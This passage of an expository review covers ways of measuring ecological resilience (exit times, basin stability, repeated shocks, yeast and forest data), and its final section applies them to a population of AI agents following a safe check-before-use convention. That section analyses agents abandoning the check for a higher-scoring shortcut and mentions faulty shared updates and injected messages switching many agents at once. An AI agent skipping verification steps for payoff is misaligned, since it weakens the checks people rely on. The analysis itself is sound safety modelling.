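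A recovery deadline can also make a system look safer than it is. In the predator-prey model of Morr and colleagues, the median recovery time drops abruptly when the populations begin to cycle. Many more starting states then recover within the deadline of 100 time units, even though the species are close to the point where they can no longer coexist.

Power grids need strict limits because control mechanisms step in if the frequency strays too far or takes more than a few seconds to settle. Hellmann and colleagues simulated 300 shocks to each of the 236 nodes in a model of the Scandinavian grid. A run failed if any node's frequency left a band about 20 times as wide as the one real grids normally allow. A node's survivability had no significant correlation with its basin stability. They conclude that behaviour during recovery is largely independent of whether the grid recovers. However, they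 estimated survivability from frequency shocks of up to 5 in the model's units and basin stability from shocks of up to 100, which may explain part of the mismatch.

Survivability is also useful when the attractor is the state to avoid. Hellmann and colleagues simulated networks of 16 neurons that all eventually synchronized, which in this model represents an epileptic seizure. Basin stability would be 1 for this harmful state. Survivability gives the probability that the network stays out of synchrony until the next stimulus resets it. It was high when the neurons had an intermediate number of connections and low when they had few or many.

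If every state on the way back is acceptable but delay is harmful, an analyst can report the average recovery time. In most models the system approaches its attractor but never reaches it, so the recovery time depends on how close counts as recovered. Mitra, Kittel and colleagues (2017), in *Recovery time after localized perturbations in complex dynamical networks*, avoid this problem by comparing nodes, because the difference between two recovery times converges as the tolerance shrinks. Their method extends engineering resilience to large shocks. They also cite simulations by Grabow and colleagues in which small-world networks were the slowest to synchronise among networks with the same average path length. Networks with the wiring that Menck and colleagues considered a good compromise may therefore recover more slowly.

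### Repeated shocks with full recovery

If a system recovers fully between shocks, and the shocks are independent draws from one distribution, the system stays in its basin after each shock with the same probability, its basin stability *S*. The probability of surviving *n* shocks is then *Sⁿ*. With a basin stability of 0.99, the probability of surviving 100 such shocks is only 0.37. For a 95 percent chance of surviving all 100, at most about one shock in 1,950 can push the system out of its basin. By the rule of three, confirming such a low failure rate takes about 5,800 runs without a failure.

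How rare the shocks must be for this formula to hold is the subject of Schultz, Hellmann and colleagues (2017), in *Bounding the first exit from the basin*. A shock that strikes before recovery is complete starts from a state *x* slightly away from the attractor, which shifts the whole distribution of states after the shock. If ρ is the probability density of shocks from the attractor, the size of the shift is

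ι(*x*) = ∫ |ρ(*u* − *x*) − ρ(*u*)| d*u*

where *x* is now the deviation from the attractor. The chance of surviving the next shock differs from *S* by at most ι(*x*). Schultz and colleagues therefore choose a small tolerance ε and count the system as recovered once ι(*x*) is below ε and will stay there. The independence time is the shortest time *T* for which the probability of having recovered by *T* is within a second tolerance, δ, of *S*. If all shocks are at least this far apart, the probability of surviving *n* of them is at least (*S* − δ − ε)^*n*.

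The test case is a driven pendulum with a return time of 20 and a basin stability of 0.987. Its independence time is about 60 for ε = 0.1 and about 100 for ε = 0.01, while δ makes almost no difference. Over many shocks, ε matters a great deal because it reduces the guaranteed probability at every one. For 100 shocks, *Sⁿ* is 28 percent, and the guaranteed probability is 10 percent with ε = 0.01 but less than 1 in 100,000 with ε = 0.1. Because deviations shrink exponentially near the attractor, making the tolerance ε ten times smaller adds only about 46 time units to the required interval.

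If the shocks come much closer together, the pendulum can leave its basin even when it would recover from any one of them alone. The bound is conservative for fairly frequent shocks because it ignores runs in which one shock cancels another. No interval is long enough if the shocks are not independent, for example if one drought makes another more likely.

### Shocks that arrive during recovery

*Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics* (Meyer, Hoyer-Leitzel and colleagues, 2018) developed a method for shocks that arrive before the system has fully recovered. The system follows its own equations for a time τ (the flow), then a sudden shock changes its state by κ (the kick), and the cycle repeats. If the flow takes the system from *x* to φ in time τ, one cycle turns *x* into φ + κ. Fires, harvests and storms often fit this pattern. *Coexistence and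 Extinction in Flow-Kick Systems* (2025) adds the example of microbial cultures that grow continuously between dilutions.

Suppose that fires or loggers repeatedly remove 0.3 of the land's forest cover. In the forest model with its threshold at 0.3, cover *C* above the threshold grows at a rate *C*(0.8 − *C*), so growing from *a* to *b* takes

(1/0.8) ln[*b*(0.8 − *a*)/(*a*(0.8 − *b*))]

The forest can absorb any single loss of up to 0.5. But if it loses 0.3 every 1.5 time units, it collapses after the third loss. The first loss takes cover from 0.8 to 0.5, and cover recovers to 0.68. The second takes it to 0.38, and it recovers to just under 0.60. The third leaves it just below 0.3, the threshold for recovery.

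To survive indefinitely, the forest must be able to regrow 0.3 between one loss and the next. It does this fastest between 0.3 and 0.6, which takes (ln 5)/0.8, or about 2.0 time units. At longer intervals, the forest settles into a repeating cycle of loss and regrowth. At shorter intervals, each loss leaves less forest than the one before, until cover falls below the threshold. The same calculation gives the minimum interval for other losses:

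| Size of each loss | Minimum interval | Average loss per time unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.159 |
| 0.2 | 1.28 | 0.157 |
| 0.3 | 2.01 | 0.149 |
| 0.4 | 3.07 | 0.130 |
| 0.49 | 6.10 | 0.080 |

If the forest grew and died back twice as fast, every interval in the table would halve, but the largest single loss the forest could absorb would still be 0.5. Return speed therefore affects ecological resilience when shocks repeat, even though it does not change the distance to the threshold.

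Meyer and colleagues call the curve that separates survivable from fatal combinations of loss size and interval the resilience boundary. When losses are very rare, the largest survivable loss approaches the distance to the threshold, here 0.5. When losses are very small and frequent, the forest survives only if the average rate of loss stays below its fastest possible growth rate of 0.16. Meyer, Fusco and colleagues (2023), in *Continuation of fixed points and bifurcations*, likewise find that small, frequent shocks have nearly the same effect as a continuous drain.

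A system that survives small, frequent shocks can collapse if the same total loss comes in fewer, larger ones. Meyer and colleagues illustrate this with a model fishery that has a normal stock of 100 kilotonnes and collapses if the stock falls below 20. With a harvest of 12 kilotonnes every 3 months, the stock settles into a cycle between about 73 and 85. A harvest of 40 kilotonnes every 10 months removes fish at the same average rate but causes a collapse.

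The return speed and the distance to the threshold do not together determine the resilience boundary. Meyer and colleagues construct a second fishery with the same normal stock, threshold and return speed near the normal stock. Its stock grows up to 32 percent more slowly at intermediate sizes, so it takes longer to recover from any given harvest. Only recovery from large disturbances would reveal this difference.

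Regular shocks also reduce the size of the unexpected shock that a system can absorb. Without fishing, the first fishery can absorb a sudden loss of 80 kilotonnes. With a harvest of 12 kilotonnes every 3 months, it collapses if the stock just after a harvest is below about 54 kilotonnes and fishing continues. Meyer and colleagues give an extra loss of 35 kilotonnes as an example of a fatal shock, but their equation implies that about 19 would be enough.

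Real shocks vary in size and timing. For systems with one variable, Meyer and colleagues prove that the state stays in its basin indefinitely if every possible combination of size and interval lies within a rectangle below the resilience boundary. Only the worst combination, the largest shock at the shortest interval, needs to be checked. A forest that never loses more than 0.3 at once and always has at least 2.1 time units to recover is therefore safe. Escape is certain if every combination lies above the boundary. If some lie on each side, the method does not predict the outcome.

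In systems with two or more variables, a longer interval between shocks can be more dangerous than a shorter one. Meyer and colleagues found this in a classic model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, in which the variables are temperature and salinity. When they applied identical pulses of meltwater 0.1 time units apart, the state briefly entered the basin of the reversed circulation but settled back in its original basin, whereas with a full time unit between pulses it crossed over permanently. Some paths in the original basin lead away from the attractor before returning to it, and a longer interval lets the system move further along such a path before the next pulse, so analysts have to test longer intervals as well as short ones.

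### Exit time and barrier height

Some disturbances never pause. The standard model adds a random push at every moment to a system that moves downhill on a landscape *V*:

d*X* = −*V*′(*X*) d*t* + σ d*W*

Over a short time d*t*, the last term adds a normally distributed step with mean zero and variance σ² d*t*. Because normal distributions have no upper limit, the system will eventually leave any valley, so the useful measure is the average time this takes, called the exit time. It depends mainly on the barrier height Δ*V*, the height of the lowest point on the rim above the bottom of the valley. Holling proposed this height as a measure of resilience in 1973, though for slow changes in conditions.

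Nolting and Abbott (2015), in *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials*, give the formula that the physicist Hendrik Kramers published in 1940 for one variable and weak noise. If *a* is the attractor and *b* is the threshold, the mean time to reach the neighbouring attractor is approximately

2π/√(*V*″(*a*)|*V*″(*b*)|) × exp(2Δ*V*/σ²)

For example, the landscape *V* = *x*⁴/4 − *x*²/2 has valleys at −1 and 1, separated by a ridge at 0. The barrier height is 1/4, and the curvatures *V*″ are 2 in the valley and −1 on the ridge. The formula gives an exit time of 4.44 × exp(0.5/σ²), which is about 1,150 time units for σ = 0.3 and 1.2 million for σ = 0.2. Reducing the noise by a third therefore makes the exit time about a thousand times as long. The system first reaches the ridge in about half the exit time, because from there it is equally likely to fall into either valley.

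A system can leave its basin well before the average exit time. When noise is weak, exit times are roughly exponentially distributed, so with σ = 0.3 the system has about a 10 percent chance of leaving within 115 time units. The estimated average is also very sensitive to errors in its inputs. If an analyst takes σ to be 0.2 when it is really 0.22, the true average is 136,000 time units instead of the estimated 1.2 million.

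Exit time can show that a basin is shrinking even when return speed does not change. In the forest model, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.7 leaves the return time at 1.25 but lowers the barrier from 0.072 to 0.0037. With σ = 0.1, the exponential factor in the exit time falls from 1.8 million to about 2.

Nolting and Abbott show that return speed can also rank two states wrongly. In their lake model, the clear state recovers from small disturbances faster than the turbid state (the eigenvalues are −0.899 and −0.797), but the barrier to leaving it is lower, at 0.036 against 0.047. In a simulation with noise of σ = 0.2, the lake spent more time turbid. With σ = 0.1, Kramers' formula gives an exit time of roughly 9,000 for the clear state and 80,000 for the turbid one.

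Faster return can shorten or lengthen the exit time, depending on what causes it. If only the bottom of the valley becomes steeper and the barrier height stays the same, the system returns faster but leaves slightly sooner, because *V*″(*a*) is in the denominator of the exit-time formula. If the whole landscape becomes twice as steep while the noise stays the same, the barrier height also doubles. In the example with σ = 0.3, this increases the exit time from 1,150 to about 149,000.

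### Quasi-potentials

Systems with several variables almost never have a landscape that generates their motion, as with the predators and prey described earlier. Nolting and Abbott recommend a substitute, the quasi-potential, which the mathematicians Freidlin and Wentzell developed. It measures how much the noise must work against the system's own motion to carry it from the attractor to a given state. If *f* is the system's own rate of change and the noise is equally strong in every variable, the cost of following a path *x*(*t*) is

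½ ∫ |d*x*/d*t* − *f*(*x*)|² d*t*

The action of a path measures how hard noise must push the system away from its own motion to make it follow that path. The quasi-potential of a state is the lowest action of any path from the attractor to that state. If *Q* is its lowest value on the basin boundary, the exit time grows roughly as exp(*Q*/σ²) when noise is weak. In a system that does have a landscape, the least-action path out climbs straight up the slope at the speed at which the system would roll down. Its action is 2Δ*V*, which gives the same exponential factor as Kramers' formula.

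The quasi-potential also identifies the most likely escape route, which need not lead to the nearest point on the boundary. If the noise is independent across variables but differs in strength, dividing each variable by its noise strength puts them all on a common scale. This removes the dependence on the analyst's choice of units that affected the minimal critical shock.

Nolting and Abbott apply the method to a plankton model with two stable states and to a consumer-resource model whose attractor is a cycle. They note that researchers connected Holling's ideas with this mathematics as early as 1979 but lacked a general numerical method for computing quasi-potentials. An algorithm published in 2012 made computing them practical.

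### When Kramers' formula fails

Kramers' formula is accurate only if 2Δ*V*/σ² is well above 1. In the example with two valleys, this ratio is 5.6 for σ = 0.3 but only about 1 for σ = 0.7. At σ = 0.7, the system crosses the ridge so easily that the two valleys hardly count as separate states. The formula also requires a smooth ridge. The forest model's growth rate jumps at the threshold, so its ridge has a sharp corner, where the curvature *V*″(*b*) is undefined. The exponential factor still holds, but the factor in front of it must be calculated separately.

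Escape also depends on the type of noise. Kramers' formula assumes that successive pushes are unrelated, but dry years often follow dry years. Pushes that persist in one direction can carry a system over a ridge that unrelated pushes of the same strength would rarely cross. If the noise includes occasional large jumps, a single jump can clear the ridge, and the exit time then depends more on how wide the basin is and how often such jumps occur than on the height of the barrier. Meyer and colleagues point out that storms, fires and harvests may have a maximum size or a minimum interval between them. Escape may then be impossible, even though the noise model treats it as certain.

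An exit time also applies only if the landscape stays fixed until the system escapes, so an exit time of 1.2 million years means little for a lake whose phosphorus supply changes within decades.

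## Measuring resilience in living systems

Most of the estimates so far came from equations that a computer can run thousands of times. Ecologists seldom have equations they trust for a real lake or forest, so they have to estimate the basin from the system itself. If losing some populations is acceptable, they can disturb many copies of the system and see which ones die. Otherwise they have to compare many places at one time or follow one place through repeated changes of state.

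### Yeast on both sides of a threshold

Budding yeast breaks down sucrose outside the cell, so cells feed partly on sugar released by their neighbours. A dense population grows well on sucrose, but a sparse one grows slowly and can die out. The threshold between these outcomes is in a single variable, population density.

In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (2012), Lei Dai and colleagues at MIT located this threshold directly by experiment. They grew yeast in small wells and moved a sample of each culture into fresh medium every day. At a dilution factor of 500, one cell in 500 goes into the new well, so the population has to grow 500-fold in a day to maintain its size. Raising the dilution factor has the same effect as raising the death rate.

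The researchers found the threshold by comparing each culture's density on successive days. A population is growing if the ratio of the next day's density to the current day's is above 1, and shrinking if it is below 1. The ratio is below 1 in very sparse cultures, above 1 at intermediate densities and below 1 again in crowded cultures, so it equals 1 at two densities. The higher density is the attractor and the lower one is the threshold. The researchers estimated the threshold by fitting a curve to cultures on both sides of it, so they did not need a culture that started exactly there.

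They repeated this at several dilution factors. According to Physics World, the threshold rose and the attractor fell as dilution increased, until the two met. Beyond that point, at a dilution factor of about 1,600, a population dies out whatever its starting density.

The researchers then tested the populations with a different shock, a dose of salt. MIT News reports that the populations closer to the tipping point collapsed, while those in better conditions survived. The researchers had measured the basin's width without using salt, yet the width still indicated which populations were vulnerable.

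The method needs many replicates, some of which have to die. It is easiest with a single well-mixed species, because researchers then have to look for the threshold in only one direction. For both reasons, it could not be used on the Amazon.

### Return speed and basin width together

In *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015) used the same yeast to test whether a population that recovers more slowly also has a narrower basin. Let *f(n)* be tomorrow's density when today's is *n*. The slope of *f* at the attractor is the share of a small deviation that remains after one day, so the return rate is the negative natural logarithm of that slope. If the slope is 0.5, the deviation halves every day and the return rate is 0.69 per day. The basin width is the distance between the attractor and the threshold. Both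 quantities come from the same growth curve, but the return rate depends only on its shape near the attractor.

Researchers varied three stresses separately: more dilution, less sucrose and more salt. Return rate and basin width both fell under each stress, but for the same loss of basin width, the return rate fell most under dilution and least under sucrose shortage, with salt in between. Variation among replicate populations, a common warning signal, followed the same order.

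Slower recovery was a valid sign of a shrinking basin in this system, as long as only one stress changed. But the same slowdown could occur with a wide basin or a narrow one, depending on the stress. An observer who does not know why recovery has slowed cannot use the slowdown to work out how far the system is from the threshold.

The warning was also less clear when conditions worsened every day. Dai and colleagues either raised the dilution factor by 10 percent a day or cut the sucrose by 20 percent a day, and the populations collapsed within about three weeks. Variation among replicates rose significantly before the collapse under both treatments. The correlation between successive days also tended to rise, but this trend was not statistically significant under either treatment.

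Real populations often face several changes at once, and these may have opposite effects. Dai and colleagues give the example of a wild animal that is losing habitat while people kill fewer of its members. They simulated a similar case with a model of yeast growth, in which the carrying capacity (the highest density that the medium can support) fell by 70 percent while the dilution factor fell from 1,000 to 600. Their equations imply the following values at the two ends of the simulation:

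| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Attractor (cells per microlitre) | 92,000 | 35,300 |
| Threshold (cells per microlitre) | 12,500 | 1,400 |
| Basin width (cells per microlitre) | 79,500 | 33,900 |
| Largest tolerable loss, as a share of the population | 86% | 96% |
| Return rate (per day) | 0.45 | 0.82 |

The basin narrows by more than half while recovery becomes almost twice as fast, so the usual warning signals would fade as the population became less able to survive a loss of, say, 50,000 cells per microlitre. But the simulation shows this conflict between return speed and basin width only for shocks that remove a fixed number of cells. If shocks kill a fixed share of the population, as a disease might, the population has become more resilient as well as faster to recover. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio of the two densities may be the better measure for such shocks.

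In *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*, Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025) gradually polluted cultures of *Paramecium*, a swimming single-celled organism, until the populations collapsed, while an automated system tracked individual cells. They predicted that behaviour would change first, then body shape, then abundance, and report that the pollutant produced changes in that order. Such a sequence may warn of a decline, but it does not measure how large a sudden loss the population could survive.

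### Forest and savanna from space

Satellites can observe very many forests and savannas at once. *Global resilience of tropical forest and savanna to critical transitions* (Hirota, Holmgren and colleagues, 2011) used satellite estimates of tree cover to infer which states are stable. *Tropical tree cover in a heterogeneous environment* explains that such analyses group places by rainfall and measure how often each level of tree cover occurs. At intermediate rainfall, some levels are common and the levels between them are rare. Hirota and colleagues found three common states: almost treeless land, savanna with about 20 percent cover and forest with about 80 percent. Another analysis found only savanna and forest, probably because it excluded areas with bare soil.

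The inference depends on common levels of cover being stable and rare ones being unstable. This would hold if every place followed the same equation and had experienced random disturbances for long enough. If the noise has constant strength σ, the long-run frequency of a state *x* is proportional to exp(−2*V(x)*/σ²), where *V(x)* is the height of the landscape at *x*. Peaks in frequency then correspond to valleys in the landscape, and the threshold lies in the gap between two peaks.

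The frequencies also give the barrier height relative to the noise. If 80 percent cover is 20 times as common as the rarest level between forest and savanna, the exponential factor in Kramers' formula for the forest's exit time is 20. But the frequencies contain no information about time. If all growth and random disturbance ran ten times as fast, the frequencies would stay the same, but exit times would be a tenth as long. In *Exit time as a measure of ecological resilience*, Arani, Carpenter and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with the landscapes inferred for tropical tree cover and for a group of gut bacteria, which look similar but don't show how long a state lasts.

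A more serious difficulty is that two peaks can appear even if no place has two stable states. Suppose half the sites in a region have poor soil, where tree cover always settles at 20 percent, and half have rich soil, where it always settles at 80 percent. The satellite data would have two peaks, but every site would eventually recover from any loss. *Tree Cover Bimodality in Savannas and Forests* notes that researchers have used the two peaks as proof of alternative stable states. Without other evidence, the peaks are only consistent with that explanation.

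Fire provides some of the other evidence. *Fire forbids fifty-fifty forest* describes a feedback in which dense trees shade out the grass that fuels fires, while open savanna burns, which keeps it open. Across landscapes in Africa and South America, little land burns where tree cover exceeds about 40 percent. This feedback explains why intermediate cover should be unstable, and the 40 percent threshold is roughly where the switch between savanna and forest should occur. The paper still calls the existence of alternative states notoriously difficult to prove, because researchers cannot easily run replicated experiments at the scale of a rainforest.

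Even if the two states are real, the threshold between them may not apply to any one forest over time. Singh, van der Ent and colleagues (2022), in *Hydroclimatic adaptation critical to the resilience of tropical forests*, object to this substitution of space for time because it ignores adaptation. A forest that has long grown in a dry place may have adapted below ground, while a wet forest that has recently begun to dry out may not have. If so, the satellite comparison will overestimate how much drying the wet forest can survive. It could also underestimate the wet forest's prospects if the drying is slow enough for it to adapt further.

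Forests also influence one another. Staal, Fetzer and colleagues (2020), in *Hysteresis of tropical forests in the 21st century*, combine local tipping points with the effect of forests on rainfall elsewhere in their region. Comparing sites at a given rainfall assumes that rainfall is fixed, but large-scale clearing would change it. A single patch may therefore be able to absorb less loss if its neighbours disappear too.

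### Exit times from a long record

Arani and colleagues estimate exit times from records of a single system over time, which avoids the need to compare different places. They divide the range of observed states into bins and measure how the state changed next each time the system was in a given bin. The average rate of change in a bin is the drift, *D*₁, and the variance of the changes determines the strength of the random disturbance, *D*₂, which equals σ²/2. The attractors and thresholds are the states at which the drift is zero.

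The expected exit time *T* from each starting state *x* then follows from

*D*₁(*x*) d*T*/d*x* + *D*₂(*x*) d²*T*/d*x*² = −1

The equation means that the expected remaining time *T* falls by one unit, on average, for each unit that passes. *T* is zero at the threshold, and a second condition keeps the system from leaving the observed range on the other side. Averaging *T* over the states in a basin, weighted by how often the system occupies each, gives one exit time for the basin.

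Arani and colleagues first tested the method on a single record of 60,000 observations from a simulated grazing model with known exit times. The true exit times were 251 days for the overgrazed state and 65 days for the state with more plants. The 95 percent confidence intervals estimated from the record were 235 to 463 days and 34 to 83 days. Both contain the true value, but their upper limits are about 2 and 2.4 times their lower limits, even though the record was long and the system met the method's assumptions.

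They then applied it to two real records:

| Record | State | Exit time (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Lake Mendota, Wisconsin, 2011 | Few cyanobacteria | 20 to 37 hours |
| | Many cyanobacteria | 6 to 10 hours |
| Greenland ice core, last glaciation | Cold | 450 to 670 years |
| | Warmer | 310 to 420 years |

The lake record comes from a sensor that measured a cyanobacterial pigment every minute. The record's exit times may partly reflect water moving past the sensor. If cyanobacteria are abundant in one patch of the lake and scarce in another, a current can produce an apparent transition even though neither patch has changed state.

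Carpenter, Arani and colleagues, in *Stochastic dynamics of Cyanobacteria in long‐term high‐frequency observations of a eutrophic lake*, extended the record to the ice-free seasons from 2008 to 2018. Their fitted models had two stable states in every year, so the 2011 result was not unique to that summer. But the random factors were much larger than the difference between the two states, so the barrier between them probably does little to keep the lake in either one. The longer series also comes from the same buoy, so it does not solve the problem of moving water.

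The method needs a record that covers both basins, with frequent measurements and several transitions. It also assumes that conditions stay constant, that the next change depends only on the present state, and that one variable describes the system well enough. These assumptions are only approximately true of a climate with slow-moving ice sheets, which retain the effects of earlier conditions. Where no single record is long enough, Arani and colleagues suggest combining short records from similar systems, but different places may not behave alike.

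*Reconstructing community dynamics from limited observations* presents a method for estimating exit times from shorter and sparser records. The method gives a range of probable exit times instead of one value. For a group of gut bacteria with two stable states, the estimates agreed with the time scales in the data. They are still sensitive to the exact position of the threshold and to the balance between drift and random disturbance, and a short record is not enough to determine either precisely.

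### Basin stability from natural shocks

Volcanic eruptions, fires and storms sometimes throw a system into a distant state, as an analyst might in a simulation. van Kan, Jegminat and Donges (2021), in *Estimating nonlinear stability from time series data*, propose estimating basin stability by counting where the system settles after each such shock. Their procedure first locates the attractors in the time series. It then identifies shocks as isolated jumps at least ten times as large as the changes just before and after. Finally, it divides the series at the jumps and counts how many intervals end at each attractor. An attractor's estimated basin stability is its share of the intervals that reached any attractor.

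This works only if three time scales are well separated:

*T*total ≫ *T*shock ≫ *T*settle

The record must be much longer than the average time between shocks, so that it contains many of them. That time must also be much longer than the system takes to settle, or the next shock will arrive before the outcome of the last one is clear. If conditions also drift, they must drift slowly enough to stay nearly constant over many shocks.

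van Kan and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated records from a model of the Amazon and a model of the Atlantic overturning circulation. About 100 shocks gave good estimates for the forest, except near tipping points, where it settled too slowly. With one shock per century, that is 10,000 years in an unchanging climate. Tracking the decline in the ocean current's basin stability took about 1,000 shocks at each level of freshwater supply, or two million years at the simulated rate of one every 2,000 years. They did not apply the method to field data, and they note that most real records are too short. They suggest lakes as a promising case because lakes settle faster and have longer records relative to their own pace.

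Unfinished recoveries can also bias the estimate because the procedure discards any interval that a new shock interrupts. If the forest takes longer to regrow than the savanna takes to settle, shocks will interrupt more of the forest's recoveries, and its estimated basin stability will be too low.

Another problem is that the outcome of a real shock depends on the system's state when it strikes. This problem does not arise in the simulations, where each shock sends the system to a random state regardless of its previous state. A real fire removes trees from whatever forest is there, so the same fire may be harmless to a full forest and fatal to a half-grown one. To estimate the forest's basin stability from real fires, an analyst would have to count only those that struck when the forest was near its attractor, which leaves even fewer shocks.

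One advantage of natural records over simulations is that they contain shocks of the kinds and sizes the system experiences, so the analyst does not have to invent a shock distribution. But if none of the recorded shocks was large enough to push the system into another basin, the estimate will be 1, even if the largest came close to the threshold.

### When the record contains no transition

Most ecosystems that people want to protect have not yet collapsed, so their records contain no transition. The forest model from the earlier sections shows why this makes the threshold hard to find. Above the threshold, cover *C* changes at a rate of *C*(0.8 − *C*), wherever the threshold lies. If two such forests, one with its threshold at 0.2 and the other at 0.6, experience identical weather that never reduces cover below 0.65, their records will be identical. No statistical method can tell them apart,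 even with more data from the same range of cover.

An analyst can still fit a curve and extend it to lower tree cover, but the curve's assumed shape then determines the threshold. In this example, a parabola would fit the drift in both records perfectly. It crosses zero at 0.8 and 0, so the analyst would conclude that either forest could recover from the loss of almost all its trees.

Some bounds do not depend on the shape of a curve. If the forest recovered from a fire that left 65 percent cover, and conditions have not changed since, the threshold is below 65 percent. If exit times are exponentially distributed, a record of 90 years without a transition implies, with 95 percent confidence, that the average exit time is at least 30 years, but it sets no upper limit. One observed transition narrows the possibilities, but the observer still has to establish whether a shock pushed the system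 over the threshold or the threshold itself moved.

*Regime shifts and climate responses of alpine grasslands in Gannan Prefecture, China* measures the resilience of grasslands on the edge of the Tibetan Plateau by how much disturbance they survived. It identifies abrupt shifts in the record and adds up the year-to-year fluctuations between each shift and the next. A higher total counts as higher resilience, because the grassland absorbed the fluctuations without changing state. This measure can mislead, because a grassland in a calm climate would score low even if its threshold were very far away. Large fluctuations can also result from slow recovery near a tipping point, in which case the index would rise as the grassland became more likely to collapse.

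## How many agents must change before a safe convention collapses

On a platform where many AI agents interact, a safe way of working can be a convention, which each agent follows because most of the others do. An agent here is a program that uses a language model to choose its actions. The state is the number of agents that follow the convention, and the minimal critical shock is the smallest number that must stop following it for the convention to collapse.

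### A margin of 250 agents

Suppose 1,000 agents meet in random pairs to do joint tasks. The safe rule is to wait until the partner has checked a result before using it. An agent that follows this rule scores 4 points if its partner also follows it and 0 if its partner does not, because it then waits for a check that never comes. An agent that takes the shortcut uses the result at once and always scores 3. If a share *p* of the agents follow the safe rule, an agent that follows it scores 4*p* on average, which is more than 3 only if *p* is above 75 percent.

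The system has two attractors, one where every agent follows the safe rule and one where every agent takes the shortcut. The threshold between them is 750 safe agents. If all the agents start on the safe rule and know how many others follow it, the convention survives any shock that switches fewer than about 250 of them to the shortcut. After a collapse, about 750 agents must switch back to restore the convention, even though every agent earns less on the shortcut.

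If a safe rule pays *a* and a shortcut pays *b*, the number of agents out of *N* that must switch to the shortcut before the safe convention collapses is *N*(1 − *b*/*a*). With 1,000 agents and a safe rule that pays 4, a penalty that lowers the shortcut's payoff from 3 to 2 would raise this margin from 250 agents to 500. If the shortcut actually pays 3.4 rather than 3, the margin without the penalty is only 150.

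This formula does not depend on how quickly agents revise their behaviour. Suppose each agent reconsiders at a rate *r* and chooses the option with the higher payoff. Above the threshold, the number of agents on the shortcut shrinks in proportion to exp(−*rt*), so the return time is 1/*r*. After a shock that switches 200 agents, a population that reconsiders once a day needs three days to bring that number down to 10, while one that reconsiders ten times a day needs about seven hours. A shock that switches 300 agents causes the convention to collapse in both populations, and it collapses sooner in the one that reconsiders more often.

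Faster revision does help if shocks repeat, as it did in the forest model. If each shock switches another 150 agents, the convention survives only if the shocks are at least 0.92/*r* apart, which is 22 hours for the slower population and about 2 hours for the faster one.

### Permanent defectors and shared faults

Suppose 100 of the agents are permanently on the shortcut, perhaps because their owner configured them that way. The convention still needs 750 safe agents, but only 900 can follow it, so the margin among the rest falls to 150. These 900 recover from small shocks as quickly as before, so measuring return speed would not detect the smaller margin. With more than 250 permanent defectors, the convention collapses without a shock. Locking 100 agents into the safe rule does not widen the margin, because 250 switches among the other 900 would still make the shortcut more rewarding.

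Agents may also switch together. Suppose that 400 of them run on the same base model, the trained language model underneath each agent, and a faulty update switches all 400 to the shortcut. The threshold for collapse is still 250 agents, but a single fault is now enough to cross it.

Average failure rates can hide this danger. If each of the 1,000 agents independently had a 10 percent chance of switching at the same moment, about 100 would switch, and the chance of 250 or more switching would be less than one in 10^40. Now suppose agents switch only because of faulty updates to the shared model, and one update in 100 is faulty. The average agent then has only a 0.4 percent chance of switching at each update, but the convention collapses after one update in 100.

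Measuring the margin therefore requires counting independent causes as well as agents. If the population is divided equally among ten base models, it takes three faulty updates to put more than 250 agents on the shortcut, or two if one of the ten groups is already there permanently. A shared configuration file could also switch many agents at once, as could text that someone injects into messages they all read.

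### Neighbours and teams

The number of agents needed also changes if they do not all interact with one another. If the 1,000 agents form a ring, each deals only with the two beside it. An agent with one neighbour on the shortcut has only half its partners on the safe rule, so it switches too. Two adjacent agents on the shortcut can convert a ring of any size, because each keeps the other on the shortcut and causes its other neighbour to switch. Even a single agent converts the whole ring two times out of three, since it returns to the safe rule only if it reconsiders before either neighbour does.

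The result is different if the agents are divided into 50 teams of 20 and each agent interacts equally often with each of its 19 teammates and one outsider. Six agents taking the shortcut are enough to bring down their own team, but the collapse does not spread, because an agent elsewhere with a link to that team still has 19 safe partners out of 20. Bringing down every team would take five or six agents in each, or 250 to 300 in all.

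### Ellison's radius and random mistakes

The economist Glenn Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution*, used a similar count to study which conventions survive when people occasionally make random mistakes. The radius of a convention is the smallest number of mistakes that can move the population out of the convention's basin. The coradius is the smallest number that is enough to reach the convention from any starting state. If the radius is larger than the coradius and mistakes are rare, the population spends almost all its time at that convention in the long run.

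In the example with random pairs, the safe rule has a radius of about 250 and a coradius of about 750. These values are reversed for the shortcut, so it wins in the long run although it pays less. In games with two players and two actions, this test selects the risk-dominant convention, which is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Against such a partner, the safe rule pays 2 on average and the shortcut pays 3. The safe rule would be risk dominant if the shortcut paid less than 2, which is also when the margin would exceed half the population.

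The safe convention's eventual collapse may be too far off to matter. If every agent reconsiders in each round and has an independent 1 percent chance of choosing wrongly, a group of 10 agents needs three simultaneous mistakes to end the convention, which happens about once in 9,000 rounds. A group of 1,000 needs 250 simultaneous mistakes, and the expected wait is more than 10^250 rounds. On the ring, the convention would collapse almost immediately. A shared fault has a similar effect, because it can make 250 agents choose wrongly at once.

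Ellison also found that a population changes convention much faster if it can do so in small steps. Suppose a change takes five simultaneous mistakes, each with a probability of 1 percent. The wait is on the order of 10^10 rounds. If the population can settle at an intermediate convention after three mistakes and needs two more to finish, the wait falls to about 10^6 rounds, provided that slipping back also takes at least two mistakes. If a single mistake can undo the progress, the wait is about 10^8. Ellison's modified coradius accounts for these steps by subtracting the radius of each intermediate convention from the total number of mistakes. The test does not always give an answer when there are many conventions, as *A 'Dual'-Improved Shortcut to the Long Run* explains.

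### Overturning a convention among language models

These calculations assume that agents choose whichever option earns more. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances*, 2025) tested how language models behave in the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a name and score points if the names match. The instructions described a game with one partner, in which a match earned 100 points and a mismatch lost 50. Each agent also saw its last few rounds, but the instructions never mentioned a larger group. Groups of 24 agents still agreed on one of ten letters, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

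To measure how firmly a group held its convention, the researchers reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M, and filled every agent's memory with one of them. They then added a committed minority, agents that always picked the other letter, and looked for the smallest number that converted everyone else. In the table, M is the stronger letter, meaning that groups starting with empty memories settled on it more often.

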